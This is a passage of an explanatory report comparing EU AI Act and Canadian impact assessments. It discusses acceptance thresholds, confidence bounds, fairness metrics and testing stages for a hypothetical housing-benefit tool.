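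The agency must draw on the provider's instructions for use when it describes the risks. In similar cases it may rely on its own earlier assessment or the provider's, although a provider's assessment can't cover the agency's own queue. The agency must update the assessment if it later finds that any part is out of date, but Article 27 sets no schedule for checking.

### Overlap with data protection law

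Most of these organisations already have to assess the risks of their data processing under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Under the original AI Act, the new assessment was to complement the data protection assessment where the two overlapped. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers can reuse the data protection assessment for the points it covers.

The housing agency's data protection assessment would probably describe the processing, the personal data and the risk of a leak or an unfair score. It might well leave out staffing, because the risk to applicants from a slow queue doesn't come from how the agency handles their data. Reusing the assessment makes sense as long as somebody checks for such gaps, but the new duty adds nothing if the agency merely attaches the old document.

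The AI Act requires the Commission's AI Office to write a template questionnaire and provide an automated tool for filling it in, but sets no deadline. Deployers must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority when they report their results. The assessment duty starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, along with the other postponed requirements.

### Scores, publication and consequences compared

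The EU assessment has no points or levels. The housing agency would have to describe the risk of eviction, but it wouldn't have to rate that risk as moderate or high, and no requirement would depend on any rating it gave. This removes the temptation to stay below a cut-off, but it also makes assessments hard to compare. An authority with 300 of them on file has no simple way to pick out the most serious ones, whereas the Canadian levels, despite their faults, let a reader sort the published assessments in minutes.

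The Canadian rules go further on publication. A European deployer sends its results to the authority but doesn't have to publish the whole assessment. Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database and include a summary of the findings. Police and migration authorities register in a section that the public can't see. Banks and insurers don't have to register, so a European loan applicant might find nothing, even though an applicant for a housing benefit could read a summary.

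The two assessments also have different consequences. The Canadian result changes the department's duties, and a Level IV system needs Treasury Board approval. Under Article 27, the deployer notifies the authority and may then start using the system without waiting for a reply. A finding of severe risk in the European assessment doesn't automatically require a person to make the decisions or someone else to give a second opinion. This is partly because the AI Act already requires human oversight and the other safeguards for every high-risk system, so it has less need for levels. But the Act's oversight rules don't require a person to make each decision, so a European agency could approve applications automatically where a Canadian department at Level III could not.

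The penalty for skipping the EU assessment is less certain than for most other breaches. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act sets maximum fines for deployers that breach their general duties under Article 26, but its list of breaches subject to those fines doesn't mention Article 27, which requires the assessment. Member states have to set that penalty in their own rules.

Neither assessment has a result that means "do not use this system". A department or agency can record serious harm, describe its safeguards and proceed.

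### Criticisms of the questionnaire

One objection is that departments have no standard for judging their answers. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told parliamentarians that people putting it into practice were looking for "the bar that they'd need to meet" and that nobody had developed one, according to her remarks on openparliament.ca. For example, a department can truthfully answer in the AIA that it tested the system on clients of different ages and disabilities and found differences in performance. It then has to judge whether those differences are justified, and the form gives no figure to compare them with.

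Self-grading is open to a similar objection, because the official who chooses between "moderate" and "high" impact usually works for the department that wants the system. The defence is that the official must publish reasons for the choice and produce documents on request. Since the 2025 amendments, a senior official must also approve the assessment. These checks make careless answers riskier for the person who signs them, but they are less effective against optimistic ones, because an official can write a plausible justification for either grade.

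Another criticism is that a form records one moment, while a system's effects develop over years. The non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada pressed this point in the directive's fourth review. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it called for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It wanted safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation.

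A safety case would address the weakness in the AIA's arithmetic, since strong privacy controls can't make up for a missing argument about evictions. It would also take far more work, and a competent reviewer would have to read it. Nuclear-plant standards would be out of proportion for a tool that sorts simple permit applications. They are easier to defend for the few systems at Levels III and IV, and a short questionnaire is a reasonable way to find those systems if its scores are reliable.

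### What the Canadian reviews changed

The Treasury Board Secretariat reviews the directive about every two years, and its staff describe the AIA as a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies identified weaknesses including the explanations given to clients, the reasons for automating and the timing of the AIA's release. The 2023 amendments required departments to publish the AIA before launching a system. The Government of Canada also added questions on why a department wants to automate and how the system affects people with disabilities.

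The fourth review, which led to the 2025 amendments, lengthened the form from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions to 65 and 41. Departments now have to say whether they have checked for proxies, which are variables that stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode may for ethnic origin. They also have to report on testing the system for clients with different disabilities. They state in the design version of the form whether they will do this test, and in the version completed before launch whether they have done it.

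These additions address the complaint that the old form overlooked certain harms, but the 80% cut-off and the 15% deduction are unchanged. Because the totals are larger, points from different versions aren't comparable. The hiring pilot's raw score of 33 would be 20% on the current scale, which is Level I without any deduction, though a team answering the new questions would probably score higher.

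The Secretariat's 2024 proposal also responded to the criticism about monitoring. It would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides of the system, and to use those records to correct faults. For the housing tool, the records could show whether officers keep finding eligible families in the queue whom the tool scored too low, which a questionnaire completed before launch could not.

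In autumn 2024 the Secretariat proposed asking whether the system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeded its potential impacts. It seems to have dropped the question, which is not in the impact section of the spring 2025 questionnaire. Departments still describe the benefits, the alternatives they considered and the consequences of not deploying the system, but they don't have to weigh these against the harm and state a conclusion. A yes-or-no answer from the department that built the system might not have been worth much, but it would have put a named official on record as believing that the benefits were greater.

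The same review proposed listing unacceptable uses, such as inferring people's emotions to judge their skills, in a separate directive on government services and technology. Unlike a score, a ban of this kind would prevent departments from using a system no matter how much they mitigated its risks.

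## Choosing the metrics and the pass thresholds

An impact assessment describes what could go wrong with a system, but somebody also has to decide before testing starts how often it may go wrong. Article 9(8) of the AI Act, in the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A metric is a quantity the tester measures, such as an error rate, and the *acceptance threshold* is the value the system must meet to pass.

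The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold". The phrase most naturally means a limit on how often something happens. It could also mean that the provider must show, with a stated degree of confidence, that the system meets a limit. The same system can pass under one reading and fail under the other.

A sensible metric for the housing-benefit tool is the *miss rate*, the share of eligible applicants whom the tool does not approve automatically. If the pass threshold is a miss rate of at most 5% and 60,000 eligible people apply each year, up to 3,000 of them would have to wait for an officer.

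### Who sets the number

Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk, from each hazard and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, so an acceptable error rate depends on what an error does to people. Suppose one in 100 eligible applicants who have to wait loses their home before an officer reaches the file. A miss rate of 5% would then lead to 30 evictions a year. Reviewing the files of applicants with an eviction notice first might halve that number without making the model more accurate. Statistics can help estimate the number of evictions, but deciding how many are acceptable is a moral and political judgement.

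Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. A software company can build the fast lane and warn agencies about long queues, but it can't hire their officers. Its acceptance threshold may therefore be too loose for an agency where applicants wait nine months. That agency could demand a lower miss rate when it buys the tool, provided it knows how the tool performed. A recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* calls for the instructions for use to declare the expected level of performance.

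Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the proportion of outputs that are correct. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) points out that the Act uses the word more broadly. The Commission's request to the standards bodies describes accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. A provider can therefore choose its metrics, but its technical documentation must list and justify them and give the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people.

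Robustness is how well performance holds up under worse conditions than usual. The housing company could run the same test files twice, once with clean scans and once with crooked photographs of crumpled payslips, and require the miss rate to rise by no more than one percentage point. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, describes statistical methods for exploring a wide range of such inputs.

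Neither the AI Act nor the Canadian directive sets numerical pass thresholds. In the EU, the provider sets the threshold, a market surveillance authority can dispute it later, and a court may have to settle the dispute. In Canada, each department sets the threshold for its own system. Ashley Casovan's complaint that nobody had developed a bar for departments to meet applies to test results as much as to the questionnaire.

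### What the draft European standards add

According to the European Parliament, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The standards most directly relevant to pass thresholds were still in preparation.

The draft on risk management is the furthest along of these. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), written by the joint committee of two European standards bodies, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It makes management responsible for the policy for setting these criteria, and it has a separate annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. It also defines a test plan as a written document in the risk management file that describes the tests' objectives and the means and schedule for achieving them. The German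 standards body took comments on the draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Under the current draft, a provider would have to write down and explain its 5% threshold, but a threshold of 8% would be equally permissible.

Work on accuracy is less advanced. In February 2026 a single draft covered accuracy and robustness, and the working group was about to send it to the Commission, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) co-produces. The committee has since rearranged the series. By July, Luxembourg's official list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), assigned the draft's old number to transparency. Accuracy now has its own part, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists as starting on 4 August 2026. The abstract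 in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", so the standard is unlikely to contain an error rate for a particular use such as housing benefits.

The draft on bias, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, dates from November 2026. It covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system and bias from design choices. According to the abstract, whether bias is unwanted depends on what the provider and deployer have specified for the system. If the housing company's specification requires only a low overall miss rate, a much higher rate among self-employed applicants doesn't clearly violate it. Discrimination law would still apply, but a tester who worked only from the specification might never check the miss rate for that group.

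Other drafts cover particular techniques. ETUC describes one on evaluating language-processing systems that includes requirements for applying the metrics, and Portail Qualité lists an international standard under development on measuring the performance of classification systems. These could help the housing company calculate a miss rate correctly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European accuracy standard to work similarly, supporting sound procedure and leaving the value judgements to providers.

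### Choosing what to count

A single accuracy figure can be almost meaningless when one outcome is rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app advertised as detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Because so few people in the general population have melanoma, a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. The same problem would arise with a tool for detecting rare cases of benefit fraud.

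This problem is less severe for the housing tool because 60% of applicants are eligible. But overall accuracy would still count a needless wait and a wrongful approval as equally bad. A tool that approved everybody would have a miss rate of zero, so the agency needs a second metric, the *wrongful approval rate*, which is the share of ineligible applicants whom the tool approves.

Some testers combine several metrics into one score. The F-score, for example, combines *recall* (here, the share of eligible applicants whom the tool approves) with *precision* (the share of approved applicants who are eligible). A single score is easy to compare with a threshold, but it hides which type of error caused a poor result. Weighting the F-score towards recall or precision doesn't solve this, because the effect of the weight is not proportional and an outsider would struggle to work out how much the developer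 valued each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately. The agency then needs an acceptance threshold for each. To prioritise recall, it can set a strict limit on the miss rate and a looser one on wrongful approvals, which shows the priority more openly than a weighted score does.

### Moving the decision threshold

The acceptance threshold applies to the tool as a whole, while the *decision threshold* is the score above which the tool approves an individual application. Changing the decision threshold changes both error rates. The table gives invented but realistic figures for a tool that scores applicants from 0 to 100.

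| Decision threshold | Eligible people sent to an officer | Ineligible people approved | Total sent to officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,200 (2%) | 4,800 (12%) | 36,400 |
| 60 | 2,400 (4%) | 2,000 (5%) | 40,400 |
| 70 | 6,000 (10%) | 800 (2%) | 45,200 |

The model is the same in every row. With a decision threshold of 70, it misses 10% of eligible applicants, so it fails the 5% test. It passes with a threshold of 60 or 50, although at 50 it also approves 4,800 people who shouldn't receive the benefit. If the agency also required a wrongful approval rate of at most 6%, only the threshold of 60 would pass.

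The best setting depends on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. If both kinds count equally, 60 is best, with 4,400 errors in total. If leaving an eligible family to wait is three times as bad as a wrongful approval, the weighted total is 9,200 at 60 but 8,400 at 50, so 50 is better. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that any such weight assumes that the two harms can be measured on one scale, which is controversial when one of them is a patient's death. Even if an agency refuses to name a weight, any decision threshold it chooses trades one group's harm against the other's.

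The provider should settle the decision threshold before the final test. The Act distinguishes *validation data*, which the developer can use for tuning, from *testing data*, which is for independent evaluation. Trying several thresholds on the testing data and keeping the best would overstate the tool's performance. A test result also applies only to the threshold tested. If the company tests the tool at 60 and the agency later moves the threshold to 70 to save money on wrongful approvals, the reported 4% no longer describes what happens to applicants.

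### How many test cases a pass needs

Suppose the company takes a random sample of 1,000 eligible applicants from past files and the tool misses 40 of them. The observed miss rate is 4%, below the limit of 5%. But a different sample might have produced 52 misses, or 5.2%, which is above the limit. The company wants to know the miss rate for all future applicants, and the sample only gives an estimate of it.

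A *confidence bound* expresses how far off that estimate could be. The 95% upper bound is the true miss rate at which a result as good as the one observed, or better, would occur only 5% of the time. For $x$ errors in $n$ cases, it is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

If the bound is below 5%, the test has demonstrated the acceptance threshold at that level of confidence.

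| Errors in the test | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound | Demonstrates 5% or less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in 1,000 | 4.0% | 5.2% | No |
| 80 in 2,000 | 4.0% | 4.8% | Yes |
| 4 in 100 | 4.0% | 8.9% | No |
| 0 in 60 | 0% | 4.9% | Yes |

Forty errors in 1,000 narrowly fail, because a tool with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would make that few errors about 8% of the time. To pass, the company needed 38 or fewer. Eighty errors in 2,000 are the same proportion, but a tool with a 5% miss rate would make that few only about 2% of the time, so luck is a much less plausible explanation.

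Four errors in 100 are weak evidence of the tool's true error rate. The corresponding lower bound is 1.4%, so the tool could easily meet the limit or could miss nearly twice as many people as the limit allows. Test samples often include this few people from a small group. If 5% of eligible applicants are refugees, a random sample of 2,000 eligible applicants will contain only about 100 refugees.

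Sixty cases without a miss are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a tool's miss rate is below 5%, since a tool with a 5% miss rate would have a 4.6% chance (0.95 to the power of 60) of achieving that result. This doesn't show that the tool never misses. The test is also hard to pass, because one miss in 60 raises the upper bound to 7.7%, and even a tool with a true miss rate of 1% would miss at least one case 45% of the time.

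A larger test mainly makes a good tool less likely to fail by chance. A tool with a true miss rate of 4% would pass the 1,000-case test only about 41% of the time and the 2,000-case test about 66% of the time. The company would need roughly 2,700 cases for an 80% chance of passing.

The 95% confidence level is a convention and is not in the Act. At 90% confidence, 40 errors in 1,000 would pass. A provider could also ignore the bound and pass any tool with an observed miss rate of 5% or less, which is one way to read Article 9(8). A tool with a true miss rate of 6% would then pass the 1,000-case test about one time in ten, and one at exactly 5% would pass about half the time. Requiring the upper bound to meet the limit means the provider has to collect more cases to reduce the uncertainty, while the simpler rule leaves applicants with the risk that a tool over the limit passes. Since the provider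 controls the size of the test, the stricter rule is fairer for a benefit that people depend on. Either way, the provider should fix the confidence level in advance, along with the 5% limit.

According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the most common way to estimate this uncertainty in machine learning is *bootstrapping*, where the tester repeatedly draws new samples from the existing test cases and measures how much the result varies. This works reasonably well for 80 errors in 2,000, but it fails for the test with 60 error-free cases, because every new sample is also error-free and the method would give an upper bound of zero.

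All of these figures are valid only if the test cases are independent and come from the population that will use the service. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss melanoma data with several images of the same patient, where splitting the data by patient gives a better estimate of performance on new patients. Housing files raise the same problem, because five renewals from one household aren't five independent cases. If some of them were in the training data, the tool may do well on the rest only because it was trained on that household's files.

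### Averages and differences between groups

A tool can pass comfortably overall and still fail a particular group. Suppose 6,000 of the 60,000 eligible applicants have irregular earnings and the tool misses 22% of them, or 1,320 people. If it misses 2% of the other 54,000, or 1,080 people, the overall miss rate is 4%. Applicants with irregular earnings would make up 10% of eligible applicants but 55% of those left waiting.

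The duty to document accuracy for particular groups should reveal this, as long as the provider picks the right groups. A provider that reports results separately by sex and by ethnic origin may find no problem, even though the tool performs badly for women of one ethnic origin. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that testers often balance their samples on each characteristic separately, because balancing every combination would take a very large dataset. Estimates for people in the smaller combinations are then unreliable.

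Comparing two groups takes far more data than most testers would guess. Suppose the true miss rate is 4% in one group and 6% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.06 \times 0.94)}{(0.06 - 0.04)^2} \approx 1{,}860$$

eligible cases from each group. If the second group makes up 5% of eligible applicants, a purely random sample would need about 37,000 cases to include that many. The practical solution is to draw extra cases from the smaller group and analyse them separately. A test with 100 cases per group would usually find no significant difference, but that would be weak evidence that the tool treats the groups alike.

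Requiring every group to pass separately also makes an acceptable system more likely to fail. If the company tested ten groups with 2,000 cases each, and the true miss rate was 4% in all of them, the chance that all ten would statistically demonstrate a miss rate below 5% would be less than 2%. A provider could use much larger samples, or set a looser limit for each group than for the whole, such as 8%. Both are defensible if the provider decides before the test. It can't reasonably apply the strict rule to the average and then dismiss every poor group result as noise.

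### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with perfect data, equal treatment can be defined in several ways. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027* (2023), a technical report on bias, lists several measures. Here, *equality of opportunity* means the tool has the same miss rate in each group. *Predictive equality* means it has the same wrongful approval rate in each group, and *equalised odds* means both rates match across groups. *Demographic parity* means the tool approves the same share of applicants in each group.

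In a hypothetical example, the tool assesses two groups of 100 applicants each. Group A has 80 eligible people and group B has 40. The tool's miss rate and wrongful approval rate are both 5% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people approved | 76 of 80 | 38 of 40 |
| Ineligible people approved | 1 of 20 | 3 of 60 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 77% | 41% |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 98.7% | 92.7% |

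The tool satisfies equalised odds exactly but violates demographic parity by a wide margin. Raising group B's approvals to group A's 77 would mean approving at least 37 ineligible people, and lowering group A's approvals to group B's 41 would mean leaving at least 39 eligible people waiting.

An approval is also less reliable in group B, so officers who audit approved files would find a larger share of mistakes there. The company could raise the decision threshold for group B until the shares matched, but more of its eligible members would then have to wait. This is a matter of arithmetic, and a better choice of model doesn't remove it. If $b$ is the share of a group that is eligible, $m$ the miss rate and $w$ the wrongful approval rate, the share of correct approvals is

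$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)w}$$

Even when $m$ and $w$ are the same for both groups, the result depends on $b$. The shares can match only if the groups have the same proportion of eligible people or the tool makes no wrongful approvals.

For a housing benefit, the miss rate is probably the best measure to equalise, because the main harm is that eligible people have to wait. Demographic parity makes more sense if the records of who was eligible are suspect. If past officers were too strict with group B, its true number of eligible members may be well above 40, and a large gap in approval rates is a reason to investigate. Internet Policy Review's *Standardised bias?* describes bias and fairness as highly contested concepts even in technical fields, which makes a European standard on bias hard to agree on. A standard could still require providers to name the measure they chose and report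 the others alongside it.

### When the "correct" answers are wrong

To calculate a miss rate, the tester needs to know who was actually eligible. This information usually comes from officers' past decisions. The Act requires test data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", and Article 10 covers the labelling of data and the assumptions about what the data measure, but neither provision guarantees that the officers decided correctly.

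Suppose that officers used to refuse 5% of eligible applicants by mistake. Of the 60,000 eligible people, the records then show 57,000 as eligible and 3,000 as ineligible. A tool trained on those decisions may well give the 3,000 low scores too. If it does, and it also misses 4% of the 57,000, or 2,280 people, the test will show a miss rate of 4%. The true rate is 5,280 out of 60,000, or 8.8%. The test leaves out the wrongly refused applicants because it counts misses only among people recorded as eligible.

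The company needs better answers for a smaller number of files, because a larger sample would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. It could ask two experienced officers to decide a random sample of old applications independently, without seeing the original decision or the tool's score, and have a third officer settle disagreements. The sample must include refusals, because that is where any wrongly refused eligible applicants are. If the two officers often disagree, the rules may be unclear, and an acceptance threshold of 5% may be too fine for the available answers to support.

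### Thresholds chosen after the results

Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined" metrics and thresholds, so that developers don't choose them to fit the results. If the tool turns out to miss 5.7% of eligible applicants, its developers can find reasons why 6% was a sensible limit. They can also change the metric, leave out a group for which the tool performs poorly or lower the confidence level, and each change may look reasonable by itself.

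Repeated testing has a similar effect even when nobody changes the threshold. A tool with a true miss rate of exactly 5% has about a 4% chance of making 38 or fewer errors in 1,000 cases and passing by luck. If the company tests ten such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 36%. A company that reports only the version that passed has therefore shown very little. It should record how many versions it tested and confirm the chosen one on cases it did not use to make the selection.

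A threshold can change for good reasons. The agency may learn during testing that its queue is twice as long as it thought, which would justify a lower limit. The provider can then record the new limit, the date and the reason, and run the test again with new data. The draft standard's written test plan would make later changes easier to spot. But Article 9(8) doesn't require the provider to file the threshold with anyone before testing, so an outsider has to rely on the provider's own records to show when it was set.

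### Fixed numbers or discretion

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds cannot work for the AI Act, given the variety of high-risk uses and the value judgements involved. Even within one use, the required level of performance depends on the system's role. A melanoma detector that replaces regular check-ups with a dermatologist should outperform dermatologists, they argue, but a lower level may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. The usual comparison with human performance also leaves questions open, such as whether the benchmark should be an average professional or the best one.

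The same difficulty arises with the housing tool. Before the agency introduced it, every eligible applicant waited for an officer, so even if the tool missed 20% of them, most would now get their money sooner. But if the agency then dismissed half of its officers, the applicants the tool missed could be worse off than before.

A fixed number in the law would also become outdated, whereas the word *appropriate* can be interpreted more strictly over time without an amendment. Article 8 ties compliance to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft risk-management standard equates with accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. If comparable tools eventually miss only 2% of eligible applicants, a legal limit of 5% would still allow products that had fallen behind.

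But this flexibility leaves the decision to the company that wants to sell the system. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* treats "appropriate" and "state of the art" as normative yardsticks, which are hard for an authority to enforce when each provider applies its own. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the EU's general approach to product law as requiring legal requirements to be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even without a standard. Article 15 hardly meets that test, because an authority that thinks a 5% miss rate is too high has no agreed figure to cite and would have to argue the case from the beginning.

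Tools are also hard to compare when every provider uses its own metrics. If one housing company reports a miss rate, another an F-score and a third overall accuracy, a city choosing between them can't tell which tool leaves the fewest families waiting. Mishchenko and Mowla (2025) observe that verification evidence remains fragmented across actors, disciplines and use cases. They propose linking each of the Act's requirements to specific activities that different organisations can carry out, document and compare.

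There is a convincing case against setting one pass threshold for both surgical robots and exam marking, but a much weaker one against common statistical rules. It would make sense in every sector to require providers to report an upper confidence bound, the number of cases in each group and the date they fixed the threshold, and this wouldn't commit anyone to a particular view of acceptable harm.

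High-risk uses vary, but a government can still set numerical thresholds for a single use. For example, the ministry responsible for housing benefits could set a maximum miss rate and a maximum wrongful approval rate for every tool its agencies buy, and revise both every two years. If it chose 5%, it would have to defend the resulting 30 evictions in public, whereas a software company that chose the same figure in its technical file would not.

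## When to test and under what conditions

Once a provider or department has set its metrics and pass thresholds, it must decide when to run the tests, which cases to use and whether to try the system on people whose applications are still open. These choices can change the result. The housing-benefit tool might miss 4% of eligible applicants in a test on old files and more than twice that share in its first month of use, even if the model has not changed.

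### The calendar under each set of rules

Article 9 of the AI Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires testing "as appropriate" during development, and always before the provider markets the system or puts it into service. Early tests help the provider choose safeguards. For example, if a prototype often misreads handwritten rent receipts, the housing company can send those files straight to an officer. Testing must ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. The provider's quality management system must specify which tests to run before, during and after development, and how often, but the Act sets no intervals.

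| Stage | EU AI Act | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Tests as appropriate | First impact assessment |
| Before launch | Tests against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance | Processes for testing data and model for bias |
| In use | Provider monitors performance | Department monitors outcomes on a schedule |
| After a change | New conformity assessment if the modification is substantial | Updated impact assessment if functions or scope change |

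The Canadian duty to test is less direct. The 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires a department to develop processes before launch for testing the data and underlying model for unintended biases and other factors that may unfairly affect outcomes. Read literally, the text requires only that these processes exist by launch. After launch, the department monitors outcomes at intervals it chooses, to catch unintended effects and check compliance with the law.

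The Government of Canada says the June 2025 amendments enhance testing and monitoring. In November 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had proposed requiring tests for accuracy as well as bias, and for factors that may infringe human rights and freedoms. The 2023 clause left out accuracy, an important omission because a tool that wrongly delayed 30% of applicants in every group could pass a test for bias alone. The Secretariat also proposed extending monitoring to unfair outcomes and compliance with human rights obligations.

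The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* also proposes requiring the responsible assistant deputy minister to approve a summary of how the system is fair and effective. The department would send the summary to the Secretariat before launch. An official would find it hard to approve such a summary without supporting test results.

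### What the data must be like

Article 10 of the AI Act applies the same quality criteria to training, validation and testing data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the deployer will use the system, and reflect the place and circumstances of use. A housing company that had used only applications from the capital would have a weak case for selling its tool in a farming region, where many applicants earn most of their income at harvest time. If its data did reflect the region, under Article 42 the company would be presumed to meet the requirement on place and circumstances of use.

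The provider must also examine where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and what is missing. Files of decided housing claims, for example, leave out people who gave up halfway through the form. If the agency introduces a simpler form, some of those people will finish their applications, and the old files will contain few cases like theirs. For a system developed without training, such as one built on expert-written rules, these criteria apply only to the test data.

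Canada's 2023 text requires data to be relevant, accurate and up to date. Up-to-date data matters for housing benefits because an old decision may be wrong under a new rent ceiling. The clause doesn't mention representativeness, which the department deals with in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare miss rates by ethnic origin or disability, a tester needs some way to tell which applicants belong to each group. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of this information, along with data on religion, sexual orientation and other *special categories of personal data*. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias.

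The European Union's 2026 amendment moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The article took effect on 27 July 2026 so that providers can look for bias while they prepare for the postponed high-risk duties.

The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, limit their reuse, and control and document access. It may not share the data with other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

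When the agency holds the records and a software company builds the tool, a strict reading of the ban on sharing would prevent the agency from sending the company its applicants' disability data. The agency could run the comparison itself, which Article 4a now allows deployers to do, and give the company only the miss rate for each group. Because of the deletion rule, an agency that has corrected one bias may also have to collect the data again to check the next version of the tool.

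Article 4a permits deployers to look for bias but does not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems must do so under Article 10.

### Old cases, silent running and live pilots

A *retrospective test* runs the tool on applications that officers have already decided. It is quick, can cover thousands of files and delays nobody's benefit. For the housing tool, it would give a first estimate of the miss rate and the wrongful approval rate, and show any large differences between groups.

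However, an old file may look very different from the application the agency first received, because officers have since asked for missing payslips and corrected mistakes. Suppose 12,000 of the 60,000 eligible applicants send incomplete files, and the tool misses 30% of them but only 4% of applicants with complete files. A test on the finished files would show a miss rate of 4%. In use, the tool would miss 5,520 eligible applicants, or 9.2%.

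Old files can also contain details that reveal the outcome. An officer might add the note "documents verified" only to applications that are about to succeed. A model that relied on that note would perform very well on old files but would not have the note when it scored a new application. Testers can avoid both problems by restoring each file to its state on arrival, if the agency kept the earlier versions.

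In *silent running*, the tool scores new applications as they arrive, but officers don't see the scores and decide every case as before. Three months of this would cover about 25,000 applications and show how the tool's performance is affected by incomplete files, faults in the connection to the agency's computers and recent changes in who applies. But the correct answers arrive slowly, and officers may settle the simple cases first, so an early comparison could make the tool look better than it is.

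Silent running also can't show how people respond to the tool, since nobody acts on its scores. Once officers know the tool has approved the strongest applications, they may become suspicious of everyone left in the queue. Advisers may learn which answers raise a score and coach their clients to give them.

A *limited live pilot* would let the tool approve real applications in, say, one district. The agency could then measure waiting times, see how officers treat the remaining files and collect complaints. It should assign applications at random to the tool or the old process, so that the effect of a quiet season isn't mistaken for the tool's. It should also have officers who don't know the scores review a random share of the automatic approvals, because otherwise nobody would discover the wrongful ones.

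Even a good pilot can miss rare harms. Suppose a pilot covers 5,000 applications, 3,000 of them from eligible people. A system that misses 4% of eligible people would leave 120 of them waiting. If one in 100 of those people loses their home, there is a 30% chance that the pilot will include no evictions. A pilot may also include too few people from small groups to reveal harms to them. But it can catch problems that earlier tests overlooked. When Amsterdam tried a welfare model on live applications, the model showed new biases.

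It makes sense to use the three methods in this order, because a test on old cases can stop a bad tool before it affects anybody. Neither set of rules requires all three. Article 9(7) of the AI Act permits testing in real-world conditions but does not require it, so a provider could test only on old cases. That is not enough testing for a benefit that keeps people housed, especially when silent running would expose many of the same faults as a pilot without changing any decisions.

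### Live testing under Article 60

Canada and the EU allow live pilots at different stages. In Canada, a pilot that contributes to real decisions counts as production, so the department must first complete the impact assessment and the other checks required for the system's impact level. The EU allows a provider to test a high-risk system on real cases before the conformity assessment. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, such a test doesn't count as marketing the system or putting it into service if it meets the conditions. The EU approach can supply better evidence for the conformity assessment, but it exposes people to a system that has not yet passed that assessment.

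The provider may run the test alone or with deployers. It must first send the market surveillance authority a plan that sets out the test's objectives, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the test as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The approval requirement is a weak safeguard in a country that has been slow to staff its authority, because a test could go ahead before anyone there has read the plan.

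The provider must also register the test. Tests by police and migration authorities go into a non-public part of the EU database.

A test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months after notifying the authority and explaining why. For an agency with a nine-month queue, a six-month test would end before officers had reached the first low-scoring applications. Even after a year, the agency would know the outcomes only for people who applied in the first three months.

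Participants must give free and informed consent before the test. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, the provider must explain, among other things, the test's nature and objectives and any possible inconvenience. Participants may withdraw later without giving a reason. In law enforcement, consent is not required if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on participants.

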